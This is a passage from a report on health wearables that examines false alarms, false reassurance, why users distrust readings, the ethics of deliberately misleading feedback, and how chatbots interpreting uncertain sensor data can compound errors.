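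Surveys at least include users who have no complaints. In a nationally representative Canadian survey, *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (2025), 44% of people who used sleep wearables said the device had improved their sleep, 48% saw no effect and 4.5% said it had made their sleep worse. The percentages for stress were almost identical. The 4.5% is only ten people, and people whose tracker upset them may have stopped wearing it before the survey. *Night Watch* (2026) surveyed 103 sleep-tracker users aged 50 and over and found fairly low anxiety about tracking, though some reported it.

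Some people get over the preoccupation, though a case report from a clinic would describe only the preoccupation. One exerciser interviewed for *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* (2026) was at first "a little bit obsessed" with his morning recovery score and felt bad whenever it was low. Others in the study learned to compare the score with how they felt.

### Alerts, anxiety and visits to the doctor

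People with atrial fibrillation have good reason to watch their heart rhythm, and they get many of the alerts that wearables send about it. Rosman and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being*, studied 172 such patients (average age 73). The 83 who used a wearable were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment than those who did not. After irregular-rhythm notifications, one in five wearers reported anxiety, and a similar share always contacted their doctor.

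Over nine months, the wearers also used more care for their atrial fibrillation, by an average of 1.35 visits, tests or procedures per person. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 2.68, so the true difference could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Wearers had more ECGs, more heart ultrasounds and more ablations, in which a doctor destroys small areas of heart tissue that trigger or sustain the abnormal rhythm. They also sent their clinics more messages.

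Rosman and colleagues matched wearers with non-wearers on age, sex, pattern of atrial fibrillation, social and economic status, stroke risk and past treatment, but they couldn't match them on how worried they had been before the wearers bought their watches. A patient who worries about every flutter is more likely both to buy a heart monitor and to ring the clinic. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* (2025) makes this a serious possibility, since it found that preoccupied patients use more care for their atrial fibrillation even after adjustment for other differences. Medical care could also prompt the purchase, since someone who has just had an ablation might buy a watch to see whether the irregular rhythm returns.

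UNC School of Medicine's announcement, *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*, overstates the study by presenting it as evidence that wearables "amplify anxiety". Total scores on a questionnaire about heart-related anxiety didn't differ between wearers and non-wearers, according to Healio's *In patients with AF, those with wearables use health care resources more* (2024). The one-in-five figure describes how wearers reacted to alerts, which people without a wearable don't get. It is also unclear, according to an editorial quoted in the same article, whether care use rises after someone buys a device or whether the buyer was always more likely to seek care.

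A larger study has the same problem. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 348 wearable users with similar patients drawn from almost 16,000 non-users. The users again received more care, although the two groups had similar pulse rates. Before matching, the users were younger, healthier and better off, so they may also have found it easier to get appointments. We can't tell from either study whether the extra care was wasteful, because an unnecessary ultrasound scan and an ablation that relieves years of symptoms both count as care use.

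Assigning watches at random avoids the bias that can arise when people choose whether to buy one. In *Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches*, Paul, Tran and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 54 stroke survivors to a watch that checked for atrial fibrillation and 56 to no monitoring. After 30 days, the odds of anxiety were 1.9 times as high in the watch group (confidence interval 0.84 to 4.32), and the average anxiety score had shifted 1.4 points toward greater anxiety on a 21-point scale. Neither result was statistically significant.

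Paul and colleagues conclude that prescribing the watch "does not adversely affect" patients. Their data don't support that much confidence, because the interval includes both slightly lower odds of anxiety and a fourfold increase. Many people in the comparison group had also worn the watch for two weeks in an earlier phase of the trial, which could have hidden an effect. Only six people in the watch group got even the first-stage alert, so the trial is better evidence about the effects of wearing a monitor than about the effects of receiving an alert from one.

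*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence from the earlier phase, comparing ten people who had received at least one false alert with 70 who had received none. Anxiety didn't rise among the ten, but their ratings of their physical health fell by about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale relative to the others, and they lost confidence in managing their symptoms. The decline in rated health was 14 points among the five people with more than two false alerts and 1 point among the other five.

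Repeated false alarms might well wear people down, but this comparison has the same weakness as the studies of watch buyers, because the trial randomized who got a watch but not who got false alerts. Of the 35 false alerts, 11 came from other irregularities such as early beats. People can feel these, and might rate their health lower because of them whether or not they get an alert. The groups were also too small for the researchers to adjust for other differences.

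*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, a large American study of Apple Watch wearers, followed up people who had received an irregular-rhythm notification. Of the 76 assessed, 32 reported anxiety about it. The follow-up led to five diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, so about six people reported anxiety for every case found. The study didn't measure how long the anxiety lasted or how many strokes the diagnoses prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit justified the anxiety.

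Even a normal reading can cause alarm. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a healthy 27-year-old man who went to an emergency department in a panic. He had chest pain and had misread unremarkable ECGs from his watch as signs of danger. A clearer explanation of the trace might have helped him, but more accurate software wouldn't have.

### Reassurance, diagnosis and better habits

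Most of the wearers in the atrial fibrillation study by Rosman and colleagues said their device helped them feel safe. Andersen, Langstrup and Lomborg (2020) described similar reassurance in *Experiences With Wearable Activity Data During Self-Care by Chronic Heart Patients*, which draws on 66 interviews with 27 Danish patients. All had an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, and tried a Fitbit. One very anxious man felt his heart beating fast and strangely while he was chopping firewood. He looked at the Fitbit, saw nothing unusual and calmed down. Another stopped being afraid of a high pulse during exercise because he could watch it come down again.

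The same device gave other patients new worries. One had never minded sleeping less than eight hours until the Fitbit set eight hours as his goal. A woman in the study said she could do without wondering whether she slept enough. Andersen and colleagues found that the same person could feel both reassured and anxious, and that people moved between the two over time, so an average anxiety score may hide much of both.

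A correct alert for atrial fibrillation can lead to treatment that prevents a stroke. McKenzie, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, describe the evidence for systematic screening as inconclusive. The first major trials were too small to give a clear answer, though a pooled analysis of them found fewer strokes, and the largest trial has not yet reported. People who already have the diagnosis can use a watch to connect episodes with habits. One patient interviewed for *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* (2026) used an Apple Watch to confirm symptoms and saw more frequent episodes as a reason to cut back on alcohol and caffeine.

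The evidence on physical activity is stronger. In *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (2022), Ferguson, Olds and colleagues combined 39 earlier reviews and estimated that trackers add about 1,800 steps a day. Step counts are among the simpler readings, and a count that is off by 5% can still prompt someone to take the stairs.

Feedback can also help people with insomnia, the group that the sham scores affected. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?* (2023), just over 100 people received either their own sleep readings, with help interpreting them, or ordinary advice on sleep habits. Those who got the readings ended with insomnia about half a standard deviation less severe than the others. People with insomnia often believe they slept less than a sensor records, so the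 readings were probably good news for many of them. The trial can't show whether the readings would have helped without the guidance, which most people who buy a tracker don't get.

### False reassurance

A normal reading can mislead by reassuring people about problems it can't rule out. One of the Danish patients said that a normal rhythm on his Fitbit meant "there is nothing to be afraid of". But the Fitbit showed his heart rate, and a heart can beat at a normal rate in an abnormal rhythm. A blocked artery, which causes a heart attack, may not change the pulse much either. Another patient had chest pain while running and wondered about a blood clot, but found nothing unusual in the pulse data.

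Patients who used a watch ECG in *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* (2025) felt safe after a normal result, but some of their symptoms ended before they could start a recording. A normal trace taken a minute after palpitations stop is accurate, but it does not show the heart's rhythm during the palpitations.

How much the lack of an alert should reassure a wearer depends on the share of cases the device catches. Suppose someone with palpitations has a 20% chance of having atrial fibrillation, and their watch has given no alert. If the watch catches 98% of cases, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it catches 41%, the chance falls only to about 13% (0.2 × 0.59 ÷ (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8), ignoring false alerts). Reviews of the Apple Watch have reported both catch rates, and the wearer can't tell from the lack of an alert which one applies.

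One patient in Andersen and colleagues' study had a history of dangerous fast heart rhythms, and when he felt his heart racing, he used his Fitbit to decide whether it was real. He would have called an ambulance if the fast reading had lasted more than five minutes, so he might have waited if the sensor had missed the fast beats. Andersen and colleagues don't report that a normal reading led to harm for any of their patients.

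Doctors are much less likely to hear about false reassurance than about false alarms, because people who are falsely reassured stay at home instead of going to a clinic and showing someone the watch. If they become ill later, nobody may think to ask what the watch had shown. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that false reassurance is rare.

### Whether helpful false feedback is acceptable

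*EmotionCheck* raises the possibility of a watch that deliberately shows an anxious person a slower heart rate than the true one. The argument for it is that the false reading really does make the wearer feel better before an exam or a speech. A falsely good sleep reading might likewise help someone with insomnia feel more alert during the day.

People use one reading for several purposes, so a false heart rate of 60 that calms a nervous student could also have kept the Danish patient from calling his ambulance. The watch can't distinguish between them, and some of the people who most want to be calmed have hearts that are in danger. A maker that altered only the stress score would run less of this risk, though a wearer might still use that score to decide whether to take a day off.

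Consent is a further problem. Volunteers in an experiment agree to take part, an ethics committee reviews the deception, and the researchers usually explain it afterwards, as Robson and colleagues did after two weeks. A customer who buys a heart-rate monitor has agreed to none of this. If the deception works only while customers believe it, the maker has to keep it secret for as long as the product is on sale. Customers who found out would have reason to doubt accurate readings too, including a correct alert about their heart.

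Flattering numbers may not help much. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (2023), 162 adults wore an Apple Watch for five weeks, and some saw step counts that were 40% too high or 40% too low. The low counts led people to eat less healthily, feel worse and have higher blood pressure than people who saw accurate counts. The inflated counts made little difference. Accurate counts did help when combined with online teaching about the value of thinking well of one's own activity.

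The other interventions could also be done honestly. For example, a company can sell a slow vibration as a calming rhythm and say plainly that it isn't the wearer's pulse. It is still uncertain whether the vibration would calm people who know this, because participants in the 2017 experiment thought the wristband was measuring their blood pressure.

Sleep trackers are a harder case because some of their comforting errors are accidental, such as counting time spent lying awake as sleep, and correcting that error would take away some of the comfort. The insomnia trial's approach is a reasonable solution. Its researchers discuss the gap between the sensor's figure and the person's own estimate without assuming that either is right. A wearer can then learn that a night may have been better than it felt without having to believe the number.

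## Why people reject readings, including correct ones

People usually reject a reading because it differs from what they expected, but sometimes the expectation is wrong. Dritsa and Houben call this mismatch a "data-expectation gap". The term covers clear errors, such as a watch counting climbed floors in a single-storey home, as well as readings that may be correct, such as a low stress score on a day that felt awful.

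### What turns a mismatch into distrust

Dritsa and Houben screened 5,345 Amazon reviews of smartwatches, found that 14% mentioned accuracy problems, and analysed 200 of those in detail. In a second study, they lent Fitbits to 16 people, most of them from one Dutch university, for three weeks. The wearers used an app to answer questions about their sleep, stress and activities during the day, and later gave interviews.

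In 55% of the 200 reviews, the wearer thought the reading made no sense. For example, watches counted steps while people drove a tractor, stirred oatmeal or used a wheelchair. In another 29%, the wearer had compared the watch with something else, such as a chest strap, and in 10% they had compared it with how they felt.

An implausible reading can still be correct. Some reviewers decided their heart rate reading was wrong because it hadn't risen much during exercise. The sensor may have failed, or the reviewers may have expected too large a rise. Several of the Danish heart patients interviewed by Andersen and colleagues learned from their Fitbit that medication affected their pulse. A patient who didn't know this could easily mistake a correct low reading for a fault.

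The same error bothers some people much more than others. About 14% of reviewers overlooked mismatches, often in readings they cared little about. But one reviewer, who had bought the watch after heart surgery, was troubled by wrong heart rates. High prices and good experiences with an earlier device made disappointment worse. Half the reviewers described errors that kept happening, but 4% dismissed the device after one or two errors.

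People also forgive errors they can explain. In the field study, a software developer and a data scientist didn't mind wrong activity labels, because they understood how hard it is to tell many activities apart. But the developer couldn't see how the Fitbit detected sleep, and after some odd sleep scores he trusted and checked it less. Another participant accepted sleep scores that seemed too high once she had decided the reason was that she needed more sleep than average. Nobody tested whether she was right, and an explanation can preserve trust even if it is wrong.

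Many errors cause no distrust because nobody notices them. One participant's Fitbit recognised 15 of her activities and missed 10, but she mentioned only one miss in her interview. Another participant was annoyed that hers had logged walks but none of her hard workouts. Distrust therefore depends heavily on which errors a wearer notices and cares about, and may have little to do with the overall error rate.

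### A wrong idea of how the score works

Stress scores are especially easy to misread. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 17 people in China who wore watches or bands that tracked stress automatically. Sixteen were men, all were under 40, and most used Huawei or Honor devices. Only one participant knew that these devices estimate stress from HRV.

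Several participants assumed that the stress score followed their heart rate, but some readings didn't fit. One man saw a high heart rate during exercise next to a normal stress value, and another had an active afternoon with low stress. Neither observation shows a fault, because the devices measured stress only when the wearer was still. Even the best-informed participant was puzzled that his stress values usually disappeared at about eleven in the morning and came back after noon. The interviewers explained that he was moving around at that time. The device was right to show no value, but this looked like a malfunction to someone who didn't know the rule.

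Timing caused similar confusion because Huawei's devices updated the score every half hour. A wearer whose heart began pounding during a call to a customer could see a value from before the call.

The most common misunderstanding was about the word "stress", which participants used to mean a feeling of pressure, while the devices estimated a state of the body. One participant thought his watch was inaccurate because his stress score rose after lunch, until the researchers suggested that digestion could be the cause. Another worried about his mortgage every month and couldn't understand why his watch never showed it.

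Even a watch that detected bodily activation without error would look unreliable to these wearers. Suppose a wearer's body is activated in 30% of half-hour periods, the wearer feels stressed in 20%, and both happen in 10%. In 20% of periods, then, the body is activated but the wearer doesn't feel stressed, and in another 10% the wearer feels stressed but the body isn't activated. The watch will therefore disagree with the wearer's feelings 30% of the time. To a wearer who checks only when feeling stressed, as some participants did, it will seem wrong half the time.

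Bodily measures can also disagree with each other, as heart rate, HRV and a stress score sometimes did in *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (2026) after people tried activities meant to relieve stress. How much people thought an activity had helped correlated very little with how their bodies responded. After mindful activities, the stress score was lower at 15 minutes but higher at two hours, so someone who meditated and checked the watch two hours later might dismiss the score as wrong.

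Still, correcting a wearer's theory doesn't make the score accurate. Given the Leiden results, people who ignore a stress score as a guide to their feelings may be right, even if their reason is mistaken. One of Ding and colleagues' participants had a better reason. His Honor watch had asked him to fill in a stress questionnaire during setup, and later showed high stress even when he was singing karaoke with friends. After he reset the watch and deliberately gave more cheerful answers, his scores fell a little. This could be coincidence, but he had good reason to suspect that his earlier answers were affecting what looked like a measurement.

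Some participants stopped paying attention to the score after such mismatches. The novelty also wore off within a month or two, so distrust wasn't the only cause. Several complained that the watch never alerted them when their stress was high, and they rarely thought to check it at those moments.

### How doubt spreads to the whole device

One of the Danish heart patients, a very anxious man of 66, had trouble sleeping. At first his Fitbit showed that he slept more than he thought. Then he found it had logged sleep while he was calmly watching a film. He and his wife began to distrust all its sleep readings, and she asked, "can you trust this device at all?"

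Their doubt about sleep was reasonable, because the Fitbit had probably mistaken stillness for sleep. It could make the same mistake whenever he lay awake in bed, so his comforting discovery that he slept more than he thought may have come from this error.

The film was much weaker evidence about his pulse readings, because detecting a heartbeat in reflected light is a different task from deciding whether a motionless person is asleep, and a device can do one well and the other badly. He was the same man who calmed himself with the Fitbit's heart rate after chopping firewood, so he evidently still found it useful. Despite his doubts, he wore the device for all 49 weeks of the study.

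Dritsa and Houben found that in about 5% of reviews, one mismatch led to others or made the reviewer doubt other readings. One reviewer found GPS errors and assumed that the heart rate, sleep and workout readings would be unreliable too. Another saw a wrong heart rate during exercise and stopped trusting the calorie count, the minutes in each training zone and the resting heart rate.

An error in one reading is a reason to doubt another if the same cause could affect both. A GPS error also makes speed and distance wrong, and a wrong exercise heart rate makes the training zones wrong and can distort the calorie count. But resting heart rate may still be accurate, because it comes from periods without the arm movement that causes most exercise errors. One field-study participant had seen a heart rate on a watch that nobody was wearing, which suggests that the software doesn't reliably check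 whether its light signal comes from a wrist. That is a reason to be more suspicious of every reading based on that signal.

People also judge the sensors by faults in other parts of the device. Some of the older adults interviewed by Meng and colleagues took slow screens, dropped connections or an uncomfortable strap as signs of a poor device. After repeated disconnections, one said they didn't "dare to fully trust its data". A dropped connection between watch and phone doesn't make a pulse reading wrong, though it might leave gaps in the record. Discomfort can matter more, because people loosen a tight strap or take it off, and a loose strap makes the readings worse.

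### Why home-made tests mislead

Wearers who doubt their device often test it themselves. In *When fitness trackers don't fit* (2015), Yang, Shin and colleagues analysed 600 product reviews and interviewed 24 users. They found that people designed faulty tests and reached wrong conclusions, partly because they didn't understand how the trackers worked or how to control an experiment.

Mackinlay (2013) describes some of these tests in *Phases of Accuracy Diagnosis*. She interviewed seven Stanford students who used a Fitbit clipped to the waistband. Some waved it in the air to see whether it was on, watched the step count rise, and concluded that it couldn't measure steps properly. Waving shows that the device can record false steps, but not how many it adds during ordinary wear.

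Others walked across a room, counted their steps and compared their count with the tracker's. A short walk exaggerates any error that occurs at the start. Suppose a tracker ignores the first five steps of every walk to avoid counting fidgets. On a walk of 20 steps it misses a quarter of them, but on a walk of 5,000 it misses one in a thousand.

Counting a pulse by hand to check a watch can be less accurate than the watch. Many people count for 15 seconds and multiply by four, so miscounting by one beat puts the result off by four beats a minute, about twice the typical error of a good watch at rest. Counting for a full minute reduces that error to one beat a minute if the heart rate is steady. If someone has just climbed the stairs, their pulse is falling while the watch displays an average of the past several seconds, so the two may not match.

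Checking a watch against a second device doesn't show whether its reading is correct either. Two watches that are each within five beats per minute of the true rate can differ by ten, and the wearer can't tell which is closer. Reviewers in Dritsa and Houben's study compared their watches with treadmills and friends' devices, which have errors of their own. A chest strap is a much better comparison for heart rate.

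The more successful users in Mackinlay's study stopped asking whether the step count was exactly right and compared one day with another. This works if the error stays about the same. A tracker that misses 10% of steps every day will still show that the wearer walked more on Tuesday than on Monday. But it may wrongly show Tuesday as the more active day if the wearer spent Monday cycling and the device hardly registered it.

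### When a device reports its own failures

People can lose trust in a device when it reports that a measurement was bad. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, 18 Dutch patients with palpitations wore a Withings watch and a Holter monitor for a week. The watch recorded a 30-second ECG when the patient started it. The Holter monitor, a medical recorder wired to patches on the chest, recorded continuously.

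Some patients were convinced that the watch was reliable, and others were unsure. A 39-year-old man trusted the Holter monitor more because it looked like medical equipment, measured at several points and recorded continuously. The watch sometimes reported a poor or failed recording, and he said, "Then you're less certain that it did it correctly."

His first reasons are mostly good. More electrodes and a continuous recording give doctors more information, although a medical appearance doesn't. His last reason is more doubtful. A watch that rejects poor signals should produce fewer wrong results than one that interprets everything, so failed recordings aren't much of a reason to doubt the successful ones. They are still a drawback, especially if the palpitations stop before the next attempt.

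The comparison was also uneven, because the Holter monitor gave patients no such feedback. A 47-year-old woman pressed its button to mark her symptoms and wondered whether she had done it right. Patches can come loose and wires can catch, and a patient may not know that part of the recording is missing. A device that reports its failures can therefore seem less reliable than one that does not report them.

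Some patients, however, felt insecure after getting a failure message. They had palpitations and wanted an answer, but the watch couldn't classify the recording as normal or abnormal.

### How many people distrust these readings

Good survey figures on wearers' distrust are scarce. Accuracy problems were mentioned in 14% of the Amazon reviews, but that isn't the share of owners who distrust their watches, because people who write reviews may be unusually pleased or annoyed. In Dritsa and Houben's field study, 14 of the 16 participants ignored some mismatches because they trusted their own feelings more, but the sample was too small and young to represent wearers in general.

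Researchers have asked doctors more often. Lapetina Arroyo, Pagán Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Perceptions of Puerto Rican Cardiologists*, received answers from 48 heart specialists:

| Statement about smartwatches | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| They can accurately detect atrial fibrillation | 81% | 6% |
| They are reliable alternatives for monitoring heart rhythm | 73% | 10% |
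| They are as accurate as implanted recorders at detecting atrial fibrillation | 33% | 29% |
| The accuracy of their data limits their use | 56% | 13% |

Few of these doctors rejected smartwatches outright, but more than half saw accuracy as a limitation. These views are compatible, since a watch can be good enough to prompt an ECG but not to replace an implanted recorder. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, because an email to 300 addresses brought four complete responses and the researchers found the other respondents at a cardiology congress.

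McKenzie and colleagues' review of atrial fibrillation screening shows how rarely researchers have asked wearers for their views. Of its 34 studies, six dealt with wearables that people choose for themselves. In five of those, researchers asked health professionals, and in the other they interviewed 19 Apple Watch owners.

None of these figures is an under-reliance rate, because the studies didn't check which of the rejected readings were correct.

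### Which doubts are justified

Individual cases are easier to judge, at least roughly, from what is known about how each reading works.

| What the wearer doubts | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stress score as a guide to felt stress | Justified | Garmin's score barely followed felt stress in daily life |
| Sleep duration, after the device logged a film as sleep | Justified | Lying awake in bed could cause the same error |
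| Pulse readings, because of the film | Unwarranted | Measuring a pulse is a different task from detecting sleep |
| A stress tracker that goes blank during activity | Unwarranted | The device measures stress only at rest |
| A whole night's sleep data, because it lacks one short trip to the bathroom | Mostly unwarranted | A few minutes make little difference to the total |
| Successful ECG recordings, because others failed | Mostly unwarranted | Rejecting poor signals should make the remaining results more reliable |
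| A sudden high heart rate that the wearer can't feel | Unclear | It could be a sensor error or a real change in rhythm |

The last case is another of the Danish patients, a man of 59 with a history of rapid heartbeats. He saw his heart rate jump from 80 to almost 170 while he was walking, and thought it looked like a mistake. He generally dismissed readings that didn't match anything he noticed in his body, saying "I consider it an IT error". He may well have been right about the jump, since movement causes such errors. But he had an implanted defibrillator, so dismissing a correct reading could be dangerous. The jump was worth reporting to his clinic, which could check the defibrillator's records for an abnormal rhythm.

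### The costs of rejecting correct readings

The most serious risk of rejecting readings is ignoring a true alert. Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, studied eight people aged 64 to 82 with heart or circulatory disease and found that they gave priority to bodily sensations. This is sensible when someone has chest pain and the watch shows a normal pulse, but it works badly for atrial fibrillation, which often causes no symptoms. Someone who waits for symptoms before acting on an alert loses the main benefit of background monitoring.

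It is also a mistake to ignore an alert just because it is probably false. About a third of the people who returned patches in the Apple Heart Study were found to have atrial fibrillation, and someone with that chance of having it should see a doctor, even though they probably don't have it.

It is unclear how often people ignore true alerts. In the Dutch study, the watch gave two patients a result of possible arrhythmia. One called an out-of-hours doctor. The other, a 71-year-old man, felt some anxiety but blamed stress and hesitated to call. He was also following the researchers' instruction that patients act only if their symptoms warranted it. The study doesn't report whether either result was correct.

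Some people stop using the device altogether. Dritsa and Houben cite the case of someone who bought a heart rate monitor to help manage anxiety and stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate. Many of the users Mackinlay describes stopped wearing their Fitbit regularly or paid less attention to it, which she attributes partly to doubts about its accuracy. But people also give up trackers for other reasons. Two of the 27 Danish patients dropped out because they were bored or found the strap annoying. These studies are too small to show how much distrust contributes.

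People who reject a reading because its exact value is wrong can also lose a useful trend. Suppose a watch always shows a resting heart rate five beats per minute too high. Its wearer sees 63 for several weeks and then 70, when the true values are 58 and 65. The rise of seven beats is real and might be an early sign of illness. A wearer who had discovered the error through a careful pulse count and stopped wearing the watch would have missed that rise.

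## How far trust in health AI departs from its accuracy

People believe some wrong readings and reject some right ones, but individual cases don't show which mistake is more common or how large the typical mismatch is. Karow (2026), in *Too Much Trust?*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, calls the problem with wearables an "accuracy perception gap". Taken literally, that is the difference between how accurate people think a reading is and how accurate it is, which an ordinary trust questionnaire can't measure.

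### What a trust score leaves out

Suppose owners of a watch rate their trust in its stress score at 5 out of 7. That could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how often the score is correct. Even if a laboratory had found the score correct 60% of the time, there is no rule for converting that figure into a point on a seven-point scale.

Researchers could ask owners of a wearable how many of its readings out of 100 they think are correct. If the average answer is 85 and the true figure is 60, owners overestimate its accuracy by 25 percentage points. To find the true figure, researchers have to compare the device with a reference standard, in people and situations like those of the owners. Such figures exist for heart rate but not for readiness scores.

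Even when there is no gap between a wearer's overall trust in a device and its accuracy, the wearer may judge individual readings poorly. For example, a wearer might rightly believe that 60 of 100 readings are correct but, not knowing which ones, accept 60 at random. A study can detect this only if it shows people both correct and incorrect readings and records how they respond to each.

Studies of trust should measure people's decisions, because people don't always act on the trust they report. It also helps to know what they would have done without the reading. A runner who slows down when the watch shows a heart rate of 185 may have been about to slow down anyway.

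A study like this should be feasible for pulse readings. Volunteers could run wearing an ECG and a watch that sometimes displays their step rate instead of their pulse. They would guess their heart rate, look at the watch, and then speed up, slow down or carry on. Researchers would use the ECG to identify the wrong readings and the runners' choices to tell which readings they believed. For a stress score, researchers would first have to decide whether "wrong" means that the score doesn't match how stressed the wearer feels or that it doesn't match the state of their body.

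Ratings also have biases. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), who studied trust in online health information, point out that people may give answers they think look good, and that first answers can be higher than later ones. The setting also affects ratings. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, some patients doubted the watch partly because they had received it as part of a study. They might have trusted it more if they had bought it.

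People who read a display less accurately can still rate it as more useful. In *Exploring the Design Space of Glanceable Smartwatch Feedback Displays*, people judged their progress from feedback on a watch. Former smartwatch users were off by about 19 points, compared with 11 for people who had never used one, yet they rated the display as more useful. The experiment tested how well people read a screen, not whether they trusted a sensor, but it shows why researchers can't use people's opinions of a device in place of measuring what they do with it.

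### Surveys of wearers

Wang and Liao (2025), in *Trust and AI in Wearable Health Monitoring*, surveyed people who had taken part in an earlier experiment with the Apple Watch. Participants were highly satisfied with the watch's usability but preferred a detailed visual summary to the watch's own display. Contextual information, such as environmental conditions, had little effect on their confidence in the data. Explanations of AI recommendations slightly raised trust and willingness to follow them, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

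Wang and Liao suggest that users may already trust AI-driven insights, in which case explanations could do little to increase that trust. But the survey could have been too small to detect a modest effect, or the explanations could have been unhelpful. Even if these users did start with high trust, the survey can't show that it was too high, because confidence ratings don't measure how many of the recommendations were sound.

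Other figures concern understanding rather than trust. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, cites a British poll of 2,000 adults, more than half of whom wore a tracking device. About 60% of respondents had at some point looked at such data and not understood it. More than 60% of people had searched online for answers, and 28% had consulted a medical professional. Someone who doesn't understand a reading will find it hard to judge how far to trust it, and may trust it too much or too little.

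Boxall met with distrust when he offered his wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics during a month of medical appointments. Each time, he heard that such devices "aren't very reliable". He is one patient, and the data included heart rate variability and blood oxygen, so the clinicians may have had good reason to ignore it. But they were apparently judging the whole device. A physician quoted in the American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* distinguishes between readings in a way that is much closer to the evidence. He considers wearables pretty good at tracking heart rate and steps, and advises caution with calories, stress scores and detailed sleep stages.

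### Experiments on AI health advice

Experiments with written health advice give researchers more control, because they decide what each participant reads. In an online survey, Sun and colleagues showed 142 people answers to health questions. Some participants read only answers by human professionals, and others only answers by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. Each participant saw some answers labelled "human professional" and some labelled "AI". Many labels were false, but participants didn't know that they could be.

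Participants trusted the model's answers more than the professionals' answers. But they also trusted answers more when the label credited a professional, regardless of who wrote them. The type of question (general health, symptoms or treatment) made no significant difference to trust, although following a wrong answer about treatment could do much more harm.

These results don't establish over-trust. Sun and colleagues varied the source and label of the answers and the type of question, but not whether the answers were correct, and they measured ratings instead of decisions. The model may well have written better answers, in which case people were right to trust them more. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers by a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access.

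The effect of the labels is better evidence of a problem, because changing a label can't make an answer more accurate. Trusting a doctor's name is sensible for someone who can't judge the medical content, but it fails when the label is false, as it often was in this experiment.

Sun and colleagues cite two earlier findings that are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues found that people over-trust medical answers generated by AI, while Reis and colleagues found that participants were less willing to follow medical advice when they believed AI was involved. A person can prefer a doctor and still fail to notice when an AI answer is wrong. Detecting that failure requires a test that includes both right and wrong answers.

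In a second study, Sun and colleagues had 40 people read health information in a laboratory while sensors recorded their eye movements, heartbeat, sweat response and skin temperature. The results supported those of the survey. A program trained on these signals classified people's reported trust as high or low with 73% accuracy. The researchers suggest that such signals could complement self-reports. The signals can't yet replace self-reports, because the program was trained to predict people's ratings and so reproduces any errors in them. Stress detectors trained on self-reports have the same limitation.

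### Which findings apply to sensor readings

Labels probably change trust in wearables too, but the direction may differ. Sun and colleagues compared "AI" with "human professional", and the AI label did worse. In the fertility app experiment by Costa Figueiredo and colleagues, the alternative was an app that didn't mention AI, and the versions with AI terms did better. The second comparison is closer to the choice a customer faces in a shop, because people don't expect a watch's readings to come from a doctor. An "AI" label could therefore raise trust in a stress score even though it lowers trust in medical advice.

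The finding of higher trust in the model's own writing is harder to apply to wearable readings. A reader can respond to an answer's detail, tone and reasoning, but a stress score of 64 has none of these. Wearers also see the same kind of reading every day, so they have more chances to notice errors than experiment participants, who read each answer once.

Figures for over-trust in medical answers do not apply directly to a watch, because how much a wearer should trust it depends on how often its own readings are right. The experiments are much more relevant when a chatbot explains the readings, because the wearer then receives written health advice based on a sensor reading.

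### From an uncertain estimate to fluent advice

Lepley and colleagues point out that most of the figures a smartwatch shows are predictions by the maker's private algorithm. A phone app stores each one as an ordinary number with a date. When the wearer asks a chatbot about their health, its software passes some of these numbers to the language model that writes the answer. If a number arrives without a margin of error, the model can allow for its unreliability only by using what it learned in training about that kind of reading.

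An Apple Watch estimates VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise, from the wrist, while a proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a technology columnist's account of a trial, reports that independent researchers have found these estimates can run low, by an average of 13%. A person with a true value of 40 might then see about 35. Suppose a fitness table sets the limit for "below average" at 37. A chatbot could tell this person that their fitness is below average, explain why that matters for the heart and propose a training plan. The explanation and the plan might be sensible for someone whose value really was 35, but this person's true value is above the limit.

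Trends can mislead in the same way. The columnist's resting heart rate readings shifted a lot each time he got a new Apple Watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently, but ChatGPT treated the shifts as information about his health. Apple and Fitbit also calculate HRV with different formulas, so an assistant that combined their figures in one graph could make a switch of devices look like a sudden change in the wearer's body.

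OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* warns that device makers' proprietary scores, such as a sleep score, may not transfer to ChatGPT. This may keep some weak readings out of its answers. But a wearer who asks why yesterday's score was bad may get an explanation based on other data.

Errors in the reading and errors in the interpretation also compound. For example, if 80% of readings are right and the model interprets 90% of readings correctly, whether or not they are right, only 72% of its answers (0.8 × 0.9) have both a right reading and a correct interpretation. A test of the interpretation alone would give a score of 90%.

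### ChatGPT, Google and Apple

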